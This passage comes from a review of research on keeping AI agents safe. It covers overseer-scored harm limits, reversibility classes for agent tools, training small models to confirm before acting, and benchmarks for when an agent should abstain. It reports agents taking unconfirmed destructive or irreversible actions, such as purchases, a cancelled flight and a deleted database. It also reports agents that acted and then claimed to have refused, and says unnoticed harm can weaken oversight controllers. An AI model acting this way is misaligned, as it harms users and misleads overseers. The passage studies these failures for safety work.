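Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, as counted by separate calls to Sonnet. The loss was the number of violations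 beyond that minimum. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1.

| Agent | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
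| Unconstrained (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets in both games. They slightly exceeded the 5% target, which the bound allows over such a short run. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the unconstrained agent and committed roughly 40% fewer violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target reduced reward by about a fifth.

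The setup made the problem easier than it would be in practice. To find the default, the system needed a violation count for every available action. With those counts, it could have avoided every excess violation by choosing the most useful action among those with the fewest violations. The theorem also requires the loss to be at most 1, but the loss can exceed 1 when an action breaks several rules at once.

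A gridworld experiment compared adjusting λ automatically with keeping it fixed. The agent had to cross a field without harming animals, whose numbers rose and fell over a 50-step cycle. The world was small enough to compute exact Q-values, so both agents used the original kind of penalty. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps. The adjusting agent, given that rate as its target, caused harm on 22.9%. It earned more reward (70 compared with 62), and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

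In a separate comparison on the same winter layout, the adjusting agent explored more but caused almost three times as much total harm (55 compared with 19). The loss counted harmful steps, not the number of animals harmed at each step. In summer, when animals were common, the adjusting agent caused less harm (61 compared with 88).

In a code-editing experiment, weaker overseers also kept a stronger coding agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

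### What a target rate leaves out

Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed losses average out over time, and that a delay of up to $D$ steps in observing the losses adds at most $D/(t+1)$ to the bound. Consistent errors remain, so if nobody notices a certain kind of harm, the controller counts the steps where it occurs as safe and lowers λ.

The theorem also assumes a default with no loss, so doing nothing cannot be the default in tasks such as driving. In the text games, the default was the least harmful choice available, and the loss excluded unavoidable harm.

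An average rate gives little protection against rare catastrophes. A target of 1% allows a loss of 1 once in every hundred steps, and that loss could be a deleted database. The controller raises λ only after the loss, by less than the step size, and begins lowering it at the next safe step. λ also keeps falling during a long safe period, which makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati recommend also monitoring individual actions.

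### What the scores no longer measure

An overseer's score rates an action, and that rating may be unrelated to what the agent could still achieve afterwards. In the room with two vases, attainable utility preservation penalized the agent for disabling the off switch. If the penalty were instead computed from the scores of two overseers, one scoring property damage and the other honesty, they might both give disabling the switch the same score as the default. The penalty would then be 0, and no value of λ would discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

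The required λ depends on how well the overseers recognize harm. If no action is worth more than $B$ units of utility above the default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, a λ of $B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent all harm. With $B = 5$ and $\kappa = 10$, a λ of 0.5 is enough. If the overseers barely notice some harm, so that $\kappa$ is only 0.5, λ has to be 10, which makes the agent much more reluctant to do anything the overseers can distinguish from the default.

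The absolute value also no longer serves its original purpose, which was to discourage gains in power. Here, it penalizes an action that is more honest than the default as much as one that is less honest by the same amount.

Overseers can detect harms that leave the agent's options unchanged, such as a stranger's pain. A designer could also ask an overseer whether an action can be undone, but the answer often depends on details outside the action.

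### Classes of reversible action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the tools available to agents into five classes by how well someone could recover from using them. The paper classifies 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
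| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can undo the loss or disclosure | Never act alone | 115 |

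An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion would have been at least R3, because it erased the backups along with the live data and recovery required human help. Any tool the system does not recognize counts as R4.

These classes are easier to apply than a reachability penalty, but they do not measure the size of a loss. Permanently deleting a draft and permanently deleting a company's records can both be R4. Waghmare and Sufi therefore intend the classes to supplement limits on what an agent may do and judgements of severity.

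The labels are still provisional. The protocol already lets servers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but classes based on those markings differed from the new labels for 118 of 481 comparable tools. Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, and 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels. Another 67 were more severe than the labels, which suggests that some labels may be too lenient, although the review was not independent.

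Recovery experiments showed that undoing an apparently reversible action can erase other people's work. In one, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept both people's legitimate text and left the decision to a person when the edits overlapped. In another test, deleting a table the agent had created returned a database to its original state but erased a row someone had since added. A reward for returning to the starting state would count both mistakes as successes.

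The same tool call can also belong to different classes in different programs. Restoring a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks hidden in the material the agent read. Their rule required approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and treated sending anything outside as R4 once the agent had read data. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that required approval before any change would have paused 18. Their rule would have paused the other 11 only because it treated a web request as a possible leak.

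The stricter rule triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The stricter rule helps only if someone reads each request carefully. A recording of a run also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Training small models to ask first

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train caution into the model. Their simulated environment, EffectWorld, labels every tool by its effect. Pure tools only calculate, read tools only read data, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or spending money.

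A program replays each run and checks three rules, without a human or AI judge. The agent must get confirmation before a destructive action, read the relevant data before changing it, and avoid repeating an action, such as creating an event, if that would produce a duplicate.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on examples of office work. They then tested it on new office tasks and on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The table shows results when the model could make several linked calls in one turn.

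| Version of the model | Success on office tasks | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office examples | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained with effects written in the tool descriptions | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Trained to decline when no available tool fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
| Further trained on pairs of good and bad actions | 99.4% | 67.1% | 5 |

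Training nearly doubled success on office tasks. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks, while an early trained version made none. The habit of asking first transferred poorly to the shop, where training made such calls more frequent. The trained models often bought an item without asking, and sometimes bought it again when the user questioned the wording of their reply.

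The researchers suspected that the models had tied the habit to the names of the office tools, so they described each tool's effect in its description and varied the names in training. Unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, but the drop was not statistically significant. The safest version took only 5 unconfirmed actions, but it also completed fewer of the shop tasks than the untrained model.

The pattern was similar in three other small models. Unconfirmed actions in the shop rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. These comparisons are less informative because the untrained models completed few tasks and Phi-4-mini rarely used a tool at all.

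### When looking removes an option

Both sets of labels treat reading as harmless in itself, but some observations have consequences. Opening a message can send a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether language models recognize when an observation will remove an option they need later.

Zhang built 60 small worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read must stay true. In one world, a dance needs a dragon head, and there is a 70% chance that people forgot to load it onto a van. An agent that goes back without checking can make sure the head is loaded, which guarantees success. If the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo therefore lowers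 the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Five models played 20,520 episodes in total. In half the worlds, the best plan was to leave a harmful "trap" record unread. The table gives results for those 30 worlds, where perfect play succeeded in 91% of episodes under the time-travel rule.

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read the trap when it removed an option | Success when it removed an option | Read the trap with a note on each record's effect |
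|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% | 81% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet generally understood the rule. After reading a trap, they almost always gave up the blocked change or tried it while saying it would fail. They also usually read the records they needed, so they were not simply reading everything or avoiding information. But they failed to consider the consequences of reading a record before they read it.

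A general reminder that reading can make changes impossible reduced trap reads, in which a model reads the record it should avoid, by between a third and a half for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Putting the same reminder under every record reduced the trap-read rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, even though the reminder did not say which record to avoid. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini.

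Zhang suggests that a warning might work better in each tool's description than in an agent's general instructions, but did not test this. Tool descriptions had only a weak effect in EffectWorld, which gives some reason to doubt it, although those models were much smaller. Time travel also makes the consequences of reading far more explicit than they would be in ordinary work.

### Knowing when not to act

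An agent may need to stop even if every tool has an accurate label, because a permitted action can be wrong in a particular situation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should do one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. The change might be a missing detail, conflicting evidence, a broken tool or an unexpectedly risky consequence.

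An agent passes a pair only if it makes the right choice in both versions. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The 17 models tested averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Developers have since released newer generations of models, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

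On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. Models that were better at completing tasks were not better at recognizing when to stop. The models held back no more often when an action would change something (58.5%) than when they only had to produce a report (61.8%). When a problem became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the problem had already appeared in a tool's output.

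In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, the agent either carried out the action and then said it had refused, or gave the information it said it was withholding. If Calibrated Collective Oversight measured losses from such an agent's own account, it would count the action as safe and lower λ.
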